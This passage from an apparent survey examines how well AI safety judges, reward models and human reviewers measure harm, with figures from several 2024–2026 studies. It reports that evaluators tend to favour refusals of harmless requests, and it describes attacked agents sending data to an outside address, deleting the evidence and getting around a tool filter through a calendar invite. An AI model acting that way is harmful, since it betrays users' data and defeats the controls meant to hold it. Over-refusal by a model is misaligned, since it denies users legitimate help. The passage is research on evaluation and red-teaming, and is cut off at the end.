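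In *Beyond Attack-Success Rate*, Owiredu-Ashley (2026) audited three frontier models as judges of AI agents that handle email, calendars and files in AgentDojo, a simulated office. In each episode, an attacker had planted an instruction in something the agent read. A program compared the log of the agent's actions with the attacker's goal and graded the harm on a seven-level scale.

| Level | Worst outcome | Episodes judged |
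|---|---|---|
| 0 | No harmful effect | 94 |
| 1 | A control blocked the harmful action | 0 |
| 2 | Reversible effect on the user only | 0 |
| 3 | Irreversible effect on the user only | 11 |
| 4 | Effect on another party or on shared data | 79 |
| 5 | New access or privileges for someone | 1 |
| 6 | A chain of harmful actions that escalates | 3 |

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash graded the same 188 episodes using a plain description of each step. Their grades agreed closely (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.91), but all three graded every escalation chain as level 4.

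### How an overall figure hides the most severe class

When three judges make the same mistake, alpha counts it as agreement. Comparing each judge with the program should reveal the mistake, but it barely changes an overall figure, because only 3 of the 188 episodes were chains. The table compares the real judges with two imaginary ones. Weighted kappa penalises each error by the square of the number of levels it is off by.

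| Judge | Exact matches with the program | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 0.90 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 86% | 0.88 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 0.97 |
| Imaginary: perfect, except that it grades level 6 as level 4 | 98% | 0.99 |
| Imaginary: gives 0 to harmless episodes and 4 to all harmful ones | 92% | 0.98 |

The last judge cannot grade severity, but its weighted kappa is higher than that of any real judge. This is possible because 173 of the 188 episodes were at level 0 or level 4. High agreement on this sample mainly shows that the judges can tell harmful episodes from harmless ones. A developer has to check the hit rate at each level to find out whether the judges recognise the worst outcomes. At level 6, the hit rate was 0 out of 3.

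Three cases are very few. A judge that recognised 70% of such chains would still miss all three about 3% of the time. The instructions may also have contributed, because judges had to report the "single worst outcome" of each episode, which doesn't obviously prompt them to consider a sequence.

The label is also debatable. Owiredu-Ashley's example of a chain is an agent that sends data to an outside address and then deletes the sent email. The study's table of tools puts sending at level 4 and deletion at level 3, so a judge that applied the definition literally could reasonably answer 4.

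The missing level would still have affected a decision about a defence. A technique called spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the agent can recognise it, lowered the share of successful attacks on GPT-4o mini from 48% to 40%. By the program's labels, it also raised the number of episodes at level 5 or 6 from one to three. Three of those four episodes were the chains that the judges graded as level 4, so anyone using the judges' grades would have seen little of this increase. (The numbers are too small to show that spotlighting makes the worst outcomes more likely.)

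A program's labels also depend on what it checks for. AgentDojo's own check reported no successful attacks in 55 episodes after a filter had removed dangerous tools, but Owiredu-Ashley's program found one. The agent could no longer send email, so it invited the attacker's address to a calendar event. AgentDojo's check missed this because it looked only for an email.

### Human labels on outputs from attacked models

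Researchers often test a model's safeguards by attacking it with prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. They report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which the attack worked, and usually let an automated judge decide what worked. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which the machine-learning conference ICML accepted, checks such judges against 6,642 human labels. The procedure had four steps:

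1. The researchers drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench, a standard test set. They put them to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using five common attack methods. One of the five was simply to send the request unmodified, many times.
2. An automated judge called StrongREJECT scored each response from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The researchers kept only responses that scored above 0.5.
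3. People rated the remaining responses from 1 (an explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance). A rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.
4. Four other judges evaluated the same responses: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3.

The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves and hired annotators through the company Labelbox to label the other 4,272. Annotators first had to pass a ten-example quiz, and a later check of 90 labels found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

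People rated 1,437 responses (22%) as harmful and 5,205 (78%) as harmless. The March 2026 preprint swaps these percentages, but its counts are more credible because it also reports that responses became rarer as the harm rating rose. The abstract of *A Coin Flip for Safety* on the ICML site gives the same total but not the split. If the counts are right, nearly four in five of the responses that StrongREJECT flagged in this sample were harmless by the researchers' standard.

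The researchers compared the four judges on 2,746 responses, selected so that each combination of model and attack had equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones. Guessing at random or flagging every response would give 50% accuracy on this set. The four judges averaged about 57%.

Accuracy varied with the attack, the attacked model and the request, and these effects interacted. When requests were unmodified, for example, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Responses from smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average. Some requests were much harder than others, and accuracy also differed between categories of harm.

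Changing the threshold would not have helped much. On responses from Llama 3.1 8B, JailJudge's AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance. Averaging several judges' scores didn't produce a clear correlation with the human ratings either.

### What an accuracy near 50% means here

The researchers attribute the low accuracy to differences between these outputs and the ones developers use to validate judges. Attacks can distort a model's writing, and each model has its own style. These differences may explain part of the low accuracy, but the 45% result came from requests that no attack had modified. How the researchers chose the responses probably matters more.

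People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had already flagged, so they saw almost no plain refusals, which make up most of the responses in such evaluations. StrongREJECT had therefore wrongly flagged every harmless response in the set as harmful.

This filter can make even a good judge look useless. Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses, of which 100 are harmful, and the filtering judge flags 95 of the harmful ones and 95 of the harmless ones. Now test an exact copy of that judge:

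| Responses tested | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy | H − F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 95% | 11% | 90% | 0.84 |
| The 190 flagged responses | 100% | 100% | 50% | 0 |

A copy of StrongREJECT would flag every response in the filtered set, because StrongREJECT did the filtering. Its accuracy on that set must be 50%, however accurate it is on other data. The four judges in the study aren't copies of StrongREJECT, but the more they rely on the same cues, the closer their accuracy will be to 50%. The filter also lowers AUC, since it removes the harmless responses that are easiest to rank.

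So judges that score near 50% here may still be right much more often in ordinary use. If 95% of the responses in an evaluation were plain refusals that a judge always passed, and it got 57% of the rest right, its overall accuracy would be 97.9%. The poor results in this study are therefore compatible with the high agreement with people found in earlier validation studies.

The finding still matters because it concerns the responses that determine an attack success rate. A team that wanted to check StrongREJECT's flags with a second judge would get little help from any of these four.

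The study cannot measure how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because no human saw the responses that scored below 0.5. The researchers chose this design because labelling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget on easy cases. A cheaper compromise would be to label a small random sample of these low-scoring responses and weight it by how common they are.

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) measured both misses and false alarms on 596 completions that people had labelled to validate HarmBench's classifier. Against the majority human vote, a dedicated safety classifier had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it missed few harmful completions, but about one flag in six was wrong. General chat models given grading instructions erred in the opposite direction, by missing harmful completions. These figures come from a different mix of outputs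 than the filtered set, so they neither confirm nor refute the results on that set.

### How far to trust the human labels

A 5% error rate in the labels would make much more than 5% of the "harmful" labels wrong, because most responses were harmless. If people mislabelled 5% of each kind, about 270 of the 1,437 "harmful" responses would really be harmless. The balanced set uses nearly all of the responses labelled harmful, so even a perfect judge would score only about 90% on it. That loss is much too small to explain an average of 57%.

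The meaning of the labels is a more serious problem. Annotators rated whether the model complied with a harmful request, regardless of whether its answer would work. A response with useless instructions for a harmful activity could therefore count as harmful. A judge that flagged only responses that would help someone do harm would pass this one and be marked wrong, although a safety team might prefer that judge. Labelling compliance can also be defended, because a model that tries to comply and fails may succeed once it becomes more capable. The accuracy figures measure how well judges detect compliance, and could differ for detecting dangerous responses.

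### Correcting an attack success rate

Attacks that try many times can turn a small false-alarm rate into a high reported success rate. The usual rule counts an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its responses. Best-of-N, one of the methods in the study, can collect up to 10,000 responses to a single request. Suppose all of them are harmless and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000. If its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

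1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

The attack would appear to succeed on most requests without producing anything harmful.

The researchers correct each attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision against the human labels. In the example they highlight, Best-of-N ranked highest before the correction and lowest after it.

This correction removes false alarms but doesn't add back misses. If a share x of responses is harmful, the judge flags a share Hx + F(1 − x), where H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Multiplying that by precision leaves Hx, which is too low unless H is 1. For example, if 50% of responses are harmful and the hit rate is 60%, the corrected rate is 30%. Comparing two attacks this way is fair only if the judge misses the same share of harmful responses from both, and the filtered sample isn't enough to check this.

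The researchers also recommend collecting several flagged responses to each request before declaring an attack successful. If a share p of flags is correct and errors are independent, the probability that at least one of N flagged responses is harmful is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. When p is 22%, this probability is 22% for one flag, 53% for three and 92% for ten. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misclassifies one response to a request will often misclassify similar ones, so people would still need to check some of the flags.

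The study also followed attacks that refined their prompts over many steps. Human ratings of harm did not clearly rise, and the responses did not become easier to judge. However, the filter had already removed most refusals from the early steps, which weakens the evidence that refinement achieved nothing. The researchers suggest that refinement made compliance more frequent without making the compliant answers more harmful.

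### Agreement among the four judges

The study defines a concordance score for each response. If p is the share of judges that flag it, the score is

S = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

With four judges, S is 1 when they all agree (counting p log₂ p as zero when p is zero), 0.19 when they split three to one and 0 when they split evenly. The researchers averaged S over the responses to each of the 100 requests and compared it with the judges' average accuracy. High agreement did not reliably go with high accuracy, and for several requests the judges were almost unanimous but mostly wrong.

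The judges also share mistakes. In a further test, one judge's accuracy fell to 17% on responses that the other three had all misjudged. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy would not have changed. A majority vote can't correct these shared mistakes.

Some of this overlap may come from wrong labels. When a human label is wrong, every judge that reads the response correctly appears to fail on it. The researchers released a test set called JudgeStressTest, made up of 971 responses on which at most one judge matched the human label. It would be worth having several people relabel these before anyone uses them to rank judges, since choosing responses that nearly every judge got wrong also picks up labelling errors.

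They also released ReliableBench, the 41 requests on which judges were most accurate. Judges averaged 70% accuracy on these, compared with 57% on all 100. Selecting these requests makes measurement easier but restricts the benchmark to harms that current judges recognise. A model could score well on ReliableBench while doing badly on the other 59 requests, which may include subtler harms.

### The same content in another style

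Audits of ordinary outputs can't easily show which features mislead a judge, because harmful and harmless outputs differ in many ways at once. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) isolated style by having a language model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People then labelled the rewrites without seeing the judges' original labels. Their labels matched the originals in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting hardly changed which responses were harmful.

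The story version had the largest effect on three of the four judges. The table shows each judge's results on the original responses and on the stories, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates.

| Judge | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 88% → 64% | 22% → 14% | 1.95 → 1.44 | −0.20 → 0.36 |
| WildGuard | 98% → 88% | 12% → 6% | 3.23 → 2.73 | −0.44 → 0.19 |
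| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% → 30% | 10% → 4% | 1.28 → 1.23 | 0.64 → 1.14 |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 96% → 98% | 12% → 18% | 2.93 → 2.97 | −0.29 → −0.57 |

When responses were written as stories, the HarmBench classifier's miss rate tripled from 12% to 36%, while its false-alarm rate fell. Its threshold for flagging had risen, as had those of WildGuard and ShieldGemma, while LLaMA Guard's had fallen. For ShieldGemma and LLaMA Guard, d′ hardly changed. It fell by about 0.5 for the HarmBench classifier and WildGuard, but with only 50 responses of each kind, a difference of that size could be chance. The clearest effect of style was therefore on the threshold.

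A shift in threshold can still distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models give answers with the same content, half of them harmful, but one writes in bullet points and the other tells stories. At the rates Eiras and colleagues measured, the HarmBench classifier would label 51% of the first model's answers harmful and 39% of the second's. A single threshold for both models couldn't remove the difference, because the judge effectively applies a different standard to each style.

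### Apologies at the start of a response

Safe responses often begin with an apology, so a judge may learn to treat the apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested 11 judges for this using answers to 576 prompts about misinformation, self-harm, toxicity and sexual content, including child abuse. They inserted a one-sentence apology and refusal at the start of an answer, left the rest unchanged, and asked each judge which version was safer, allowing ties. The correct answer was a tie because both versions contained the same harmful content.

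They also ran a more realistic test with answers from two different models. They added the apology to all of one model's answers and measured how much that model's win rate changed. The table shows the results for five of the judges, along with the share of verdicts that changed when a judge repeated the same task.

| Judge | Verdicts changed on repetition | Net preference for the apology, near-identical pairs | Shift in model win rate |
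|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 8x7B | 0.0% | 40 points | 5 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.1% | 46 points | 4 points |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | 97 points | 15 points |
| Command R | 1.6% | −49 points | −8 points |
| Command R Plus | 0.7% | −2 points | 1 point |

GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the apologetic version. (The paper's text gives the largest preference as 98%, slightly above the value in its table.) Mistral 8x7B gave the same verdicts on every repetition, but it still had a net preference of 40 points for the apologetic version, even though the apology did not make the output safer.

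A response that begins with an apology is arguably very slightly safer, since it at least signals that the request is a problem. If so, a judge could choose it nearly every time without giving the apology much weight, because the two responses are otherwise identical. The shift in win rates is a better guide to practical harm. It never exceeded 15 points, but that is still larger than many of the differences between models that researchers report. Swapping the order of the two answers shifted one judge's win rates even more, by 29 points.

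Agreement with people did not show which judges were robust. It ranged from 62% to 71% and tended to be higher for larger models, but larger models weren't consistently less sensitive to apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that if most safe answers in a labelled set contain an apology, a judge can agree with the labels just by detecting apologies.

They had more success with a jury of three judges, chosen partly because their biases ran in opposite directions. The jury was less sensitive than most individual judges, though apologies and answer order still affected it. Choosing such a jury requires knowing each member's biases in advance, which a developer can learn from tests like these but not from the judges' agreement. All 11 judges date from 2024 or earlier, so these effects may differ in size for current models.

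### High agreement when nearly every verdict is "safe"

Agreement statistics can also make judges with almost nothing in common look consistent. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* compares six judges on responses to requests concerning violence and other overt harms, and to requests for automated decisions or advice in regulated fields, such as estimating a named person's credit score.

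Gemma 3 27B agreed with another judge on the safety of the regulated responses 84.6% of the time on average, but its average kappa was only 0.02. Kappa can be this low despite high agreement because it corrects for agreement expected by chance. Two judges that each called 92% of responses safe at random would agree on 0.92² + 0.08² = 85% of them.

The six judges had a raw agreement on safety of 73.8% and a Krippendorff's alpha of −0.04 on the English responses. They agreed much more on the violence requests, where the harm was obvious, with a raw agreement of 92.0% and an alpha of 0.60. The difference of about 18 points in raw agreement greatly understates this contrast.

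Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which called most of the regulated responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. GPT-4o mini did roughly the reverse, using only one safety label for these responses across all six languages. Its verdicts therefore matched 100% of the time, and alpha couldn't be computed.

The study had no trusted labels, so it can't show which judge was right. But the judges' disagreement limits how many of them could be right. If one judge were always right, its kappa with any other judge would equal that other judge's kappa with the truth. No judge's average kappa with the others on these responses was above 0.10, so probably at most one of the six was close to accurate. The researchers warn that kappa becomes unstable when one label is very rare, so the small differences between these values mean little.

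One example suggests that even a single judge did not apply a consistent standard. A model had predicted that a loan applicant's credit score was between 700 and 750, with no explanation or disclaimer. Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled the English response safe but labeled its Hindi translation unsafe because the disclaimer was missing. A human annotator agreed with the unsafe label. The researchers found that this judge was generally better at identifying appropriate content than at detecting omissions, which were also a problem for judges of clinical notes.

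### Judges that keep their own definition of safety

Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other five judges may have been using different definitions of "safe". Different definitions could also explain part of the disagreement in Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's study, where the human annotators had a detailed rubric and training that the judges did not receive. One remedy is to put the intended definition in the judge's prompt.

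*Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 judges, including general models and specialised safety judges, changed their verdicts when given new information about a case or a different definition of safety. The judges could learn from new information, but they were generally unlikely to change their verdicts when the context or definition conflicted with what they already treated as safe.

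This finding seems to conflict with *SameFact*, where changing an explicit rule from permitting an action to forbidding it raised the rate of "block" verdicts by 84 to 95 percentage points. The two findings are compatible if judges readily apply a rule about what is permitted but resist a new account of what counts as harmful. The rules in *SameFact* may also have rarely gone against the models' existing views, since most people would expect a forbidden upload to be blocked.

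The difference matters most to organisations with unusual policies. A hospital may want a judge to allow frank discussion of overdoses, and a children's service may want it to flag material that is harmless for adults. If the judge applies its own definition instead of theirs, it will raise false alarms at the hospital and miss violations at the children's service. A validation study that used the ordinary definition would reveal neither problem.

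A developer can test whether a judge ignores the stated policy by using matched pairs that present the same output under two policies, one that the output violates and one that it complies with. A judge that ignores the policy will have a Δ of zero on these pairs.

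## Benchmarks of reward models and pairwise judges

A reward model's scores come with no threshold for what counts as unsafe, so researchers test it on pairs of responses to the same prompt. The model gets a pair right if it scores the better response higher. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs it gets right, and random guessing gives 50%.

Pairwise accuracy, like the training of the reward model, depends only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Adding 10 to every score for one prompt and subtracting 10 from every score for another would affect neither. A reward model with 100% pairwise accuracy may therefore score a dangerous answer to one prompt above a safe answer to another, so that no single threshold would accept the safe answer and reject the dangerous one. Pairwise accuracy resembles AUC without the comparisons across prompts.

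### How an average can hide a safety failure

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) tested more than 80 reward models on 2,985 pairs covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The overall score also includes some older test sets at half weight.

A safety problem can have little effect on a model's overall score. Two versions of a small model called Zephyr differ only in how their developers filtered the training data. Safety accuracy falls from 74.3% in the first version to 61.0% in the second, a drop that Lambert and colleagues attribute to the removal of refusals from the data. The overall score falls only from 73.4 to 71.8, partly because the second version does better on chat.

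An average over the safety pairs can also mislead, depending on how often refusal is the right answer. RewardBench pairs a refusal with an answer for each prompt it takes from XSTest, a set that Röttger and colleagues published in 2023. The refusal is the better response for the 154 dangerous prompts, such as a request for instructions to make a bomb. The answer is better for the 250 prompts that are harmless but contain alarming words, such as a question about how to kill an enemy in a video game.

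If preferring a refusal counts as a flag, accuracy on the dangerous prompts is the hit rate H, and the error rate on the harmless ones is the false-alarm rate F.

| Reward model | H, dangerous prompts | F, harmless look-alikes | H − F | Published safety average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starling 34B | 97.4% | 6.4% | 0.91 | 88.2 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 100% | 12.8% | 0.87 | 92.2 |
| StableLM 2 12B | 91.6% | 43.2% | 0.48 | 82.6 |
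| Qwen1.5 14B | 80.5% | 58.4% | 0.22 | 76.3 |
| UltraRM 13B | 66.2% | 5.2% | 0.61 | 54.3 |

Qwen1.5 14B preferred a refusal for more than half of the harmless prompts, yet its safety average is 22 points above UltraRM's. (The published averages don't quite match the stated weighting by number of prompts, which would give Qwen about 71 and UltraRM about 58.) The average favors reward models that prefer refusals because refusing is right for 490 of the 740 safety prompts. A model that always preferred refusals would get 66% of the safety pairs right, more than UltraRM, and 92% of all 2,985 pairs if it made no mistakes outside safety.

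UltraRM isn't a safe choice either. It scored the harmful answer above the refusal 82% of the time on a separate subset of 100 dangerous requests. The XSTest columns alone would not have shown how severe this problem was.

XSTest is much closer to a test of discrimination than the RewardBench average is, but its prompts in RewardBench are not matched pairs. The safe and unsafe prompts are not equal in number, and a question about video games differs from a request for a bomb in more than one fact. The response pairs also test whether a reward model recognises a dangerous *request*. Once it has, it only has to tell a refusal from an answer, which is usually obvious from the first sentence.

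### Small errors in attractive packaging

Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) point out in *RM-Bench* that the builders of early benchmarks commonly made non-safety pairs by taking the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model could then do well on these pairs by recognising the strong model's style.

For chat, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o write a correct answer and then insert a factual error into it, and human annotators checked both versions. In one example, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the faulty one replaces "superposition" with "entanglement". One reward model scored the correct answer 4.48 and the faulty answer 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the faulty answer raised its score to 4.66.

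RM-Bench has three versions of each correct and each faulty response: short, long in plain text, and long with Markdown formatting. Comparing every correct version with every faulty one gives nine comparisons per prompt. In the three "hard" ones, the faulty response has the more elaborate style. Skywork-Reward, one of the best reward models at the time, averaged 70.1% overall but only 46.6% on the hard comparisons, where it preferred the more elaborate faulty response slightly more often than the correct one. Eiras and colleagues found in their rewriting experiment that style also affects dedicated safety judges.

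The safety part of RM-Bench has less control over such cues. For its 284 harmful requests, the better response is a refusal by GPT-4o and the worse one is a harmful answer from a version of Llama 3.1 8B without safety training, so the responses differ in author as well as in whether they comply. Another 157 prompts are harmless look-alikes from XSTest, for which the refusal is the wrong choice. *AdaJudge* (2026) lists the two groups as separate domains, which is better than combining them because a reward model that always favoured refusals would score 64% on the combined set.

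### One right answer among four

RewardBench 2, by Malik and colleagues, has 1,865 prompts in six subsets, including 450 on safety. In most subsets, each prompt has one correct response and three incorrect ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. Leading models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

Part of that drop comes from the format. If scores for good and bad responses follow two bell curves of equal width, a reward model that picks the right response out of four 80% of the time would pick the right one out of two about 91% of the time. A safety score of 80% on RewardBench 2 can therefore reflect about the same ability as a score of 91% on the original.

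The table shows the overall and safety scores of some evaluators. Malik and colleagues trained the last three themselves on the same combined preference data.

| Evaluator | Overall | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 | 96.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, as a judge | 79.5 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4, as a judge | 76.5 | 89.5 |
| Skywork-Reward v0.2, Gemma 2 27B | 75.3 | 96.9 |
| Reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 79.8 |
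| Reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 89.6 |
| Reward model built on Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.2 | 89.8 |

Of the last three models, the one with the highest overall score has the lowest safety score. It fails on about 91 of the 450 safety prompts, while the Tulu model, which scores 5 points lower overall, fails on about 46. The Llama 3.1 8B model's scores also varied with its training data. Training on one preference collection gave it 92.0 for safety and 62.5 for factuality, while training on another gave it 86.7 and 75.4.

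These scores are from 2025 models, so they don't show how well current judges do. Researchers still use the benchmark, for example in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). Commercial judges' scores may be too low, because their providers' filters may have blocked some of the safety prompts.

The larger problem is that every safety item in RewardBench 2 has one response that declines the request and three that comply. (For some kinds of request, the scoring rules accept a partial refusal.) An evaluator that always favoured refusals could therefore score close to 100%. The benchmark improves on its predecessor by using harder and mostly unpublished prompts, but its safety score is essentially a hit rate, because it has no harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones to measure false alarms. A high score needs checking against something like XSTest, which has such prompts, before it counts as evidence of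 discrimination.

Some items also depend on a debatable view of when to refuse. In one published example, a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun, and the response labeled correct is a refusal because of the risk of infection. A developer who would let a model answer such questions could reasonably prefer a reward model that gets this item wrong.

For a safety gate, the most important comparison is between a dangerous answer and a safe, helpful answer to the same question, and none of the three benchmarks focuses on it. A safe answer is very easy to recognise when it is a refusal.

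### Judging each pair in both orders

A reward model scores each response separately, so the order of the responses can't affect the result. A language model that reads both responses in one prompt may favour whichever comes first. *Beyond Rubrics* shuffles the responses. This prevents such a bias from systematically helping or hurting the correct one, but it doesn't show which verdicts depended on position.

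*Does Context Matter?* (Xu, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents ContextualJudgeBench, a benchmark of 2,000 pairs of answers or summaries based on supplied documents. The judge compares each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. The main measure is consistent accuracy, the share of pairs for which the judge picks the right response both times. Guessing at random each time would give 25%.

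Consistent accuracy combines repeatability and correctness in one number, so very different judges can have the same value. The four judges in this table are hypothetical.

| Judge | Consistent accuracy | Same choice in both orders | Accuracy in a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first response | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| Guesses | 25% | 50% | 50% |
| Ignores order, but is wrong on half of the pairs | 50% | 100% | 50% |
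| Is right on half of the pairs and picks the first response on the rest | 50% | 50% | 75% |

The last two judges have the same consistent accuracy but need different remedies. Averaging over both orders would turn the fourth judge's doubtful verdicts into ties, but it wouldn't change the third judge's errors, which occur in both orders. Xu and colleagues also report consistency and single-run accuracy, so a developer can tell the two judges apart.

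Two of the benchmark's eight parts form a contrast like XSTest's, but about missing evidence instead of danger. The judge should prefer the response that answers the question in the part where the documents contain the answer, and the response that declines in the part where they don't. OpenAI's o1 had the best average over all eight parts, at 55.3%. It scored 96.0% when the answer was available and 48.4% when it wasn't. A specialist judge, Skywork-Critic 70B, scored 82.4% and 11.2% on the same two parts.

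Skywork-Critic probably scored 11.2% because it preferred responses that give an answer, even an invented one. A judge that mostly followed position could also score that low, but it couldn't have reached 82.4% on the other part. Xu and colleagues suggest that training a model as a judge may unintentionally contribute to this preference. Three specialist judges with 8 billion parameters scored between 12% and 26% when the answer was missing, while Llama 3.1 8B, a general model, scored 43.2%.

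GPT-4o checked whether six judges' explanations applied the right criterion. On average, consistent accuracy fell by about 20 points when only choices made for the right reason counted. The drop was small for refusals and factual faithfulness and larger for completeness and conciseness. GPT-4o may have misread some explanations, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

### Selecting the best of several responses

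Developers use reward models and judges for best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses to a prompt and the system returns the one with the highest score. Selection makes the output safer only if the scores separate dangerous responses from the others. If one of eight responses is dangerous and all eight have the same score, a random choice among them returns the dangerous one 12.5% of the time, as often as it would without scores.

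If the scores of safe and dangerous responses follow bell curves of equal width, and the dangerous response loses 76% of its comparisons with safe ones, the system will return it about 2.2% of the time. If it wins 76% of them instead, the system will return it about 39% of the time and would be safer without the reward model. UltraRM would do even worse, because it prefers the harmful answer in 82% of pairs.

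Overall measures can miss this problem because they include comparisons across prompts. Suppose there are 100 prompts with eight responses each. Half of the prompts are on ordinary topics and have only safe responses, and the other half are on dangerous topics, each with one dangerous response. Like Evaluator B in the first worked example, a scorer gives every response on a dangerous topic a high score for danger and every other response a low one. Its overall AUC is

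(400 + ½ × 350) / 750 = 0.77

because each dangerous response scores higher than the 400 on ordinary topics and ties with the 350 safe ones on dangerous topics. But all eight responses to any one prompt tie, so selection still returns a dangerous response to one in eight of the prompts on dangerous topics.

Malik and colleagues found that benchmark scores predict how well reward models select responses on tests of ordinary abilities. Across 113 reward models, the average RewardBench 2 score correlated at 0.87 with performance when each model chose among 16 responses. The selection tasks covered mathematics, coding, knowledge and instruction following, but not safety, so the correlation may not hold for dangerous outputs.

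RewardBench 2 scores were a worse guide to how well a reward model would work in training. One reward model with a score of 72.9 raised a language model's average on nine tasks only from 54.1 to 54.5, while another with a score of 49.8 raised it to 60.2. The higher-scoring reward model was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while the language model being trained was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which derives from the same base model but had different later training. Malik and colleagues found that results fell most when the reward model started from a different model than the one being trained.

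### When overall agreement predicts poor choices

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how far agreement across prompts can overstate a judge's usefulness for selection. GPT-5 scored four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, on a scale from 0 to 100. Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores for general quality that came with the data, and calculated how much of the possible gain selection achieved:

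recovery = (quality of judge's choice − quality of random choice) / (quality of best choice − quality of random choice)

The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, which many teams would consider adequate. Recovery was only 21.0%, and the judge picked the best of the four responses 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

Most of the agreement was about which prompts had good responses. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. When every response to a prompt is poor, giving them all low scores raises the overall correlation but doesn't help choose among them. After Landesberg subtracted each prompt's average, the correlation fell to 0.27.

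Frequent ties made the problem worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of the pairs it scored were tied. For 99% of prompts, at least two responses shared the top score.

Every figure improved when Landesberg added an easy case to each prompt, a fifth response that was deliberately unhelpful. The correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, but the judge was no better at choosing among the original four responses. Plainly harmless outputs inflate a safety judge's accuracy in the same way.

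Five other judges scored a smaller sample of 500 prompts.

| Judge | Overall correlation | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

Overall correlation ranks these five judges in the same order as recovery, so it would have identified the best one. Correlation within prompts reverses the order of Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 mini. At least in this small sample, overall correlation is therefore more misleading about how much selection will gain than about which judge to use.

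Recalibrating the scores without changing their order raised overall correlation by about 23% on average but barely changed recovery (−0.3 percentage points), because selection depends on the order of the scores within each prompt.

Showing GPT-5 two responses together helped more. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, so the judge could often detect a difference that was missing from its separate scores. This gain may not carry over to larger sets. With four responses and a fixed budget, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each response separately, both for GPT-4.1 mini and in a pilot with GPT-5.

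The main data set also has responses from several models or system prompts, whereas best-of-N selection usually draws all responses from one model. In a pilot with 24 prompts and repeated samples from a single model, overall correlation was 0.70 but recovery was 2.2%. That sample is too small for a firm estimate, and its reference scores came from GPT-5.2. None of Landesberg's reference scores measures danger specifically, so a developer who relies on selection for safety would have to repeat the test using several responses to the same prompt, each labeled for whether it is dangerous.

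## Studies of human reviewers

People review cases that an automated evaluator has passed or flagged, and they supply the labels that researchers use to test these evaluators. Both roles require people to tell dangerous cases from harmless look-alikes. Psychologists have measured this kind of ability in tasks such as matching faces and searching X-ray images. Recent studies have compared doctors and law students with language-model judges.

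### Reviewing the mistakes of face recognition systems

A face recognition system scores how similar two photographs are and declares a match if the score exceeds a threshold. In border control and police work, a person often reviews these matches. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) measured how often people catch false matches, where the photographs show different people.

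The researchers ran four commercial algorithms of similar accuracy on 2,290 high-quality photographs. For each algorithm, they sorted the false matches into three bands by how strict a threshold they would pass, and took the three highest-scoring pairs from each band. They also chose three true matches that scored just above the strictest threshold. Each of 801 untrained volunteers saw the twelve pairs from one algorithm in random order, without the algorithm's verdict, and rated them on a seven-point scale from certainly different to certainly the same.

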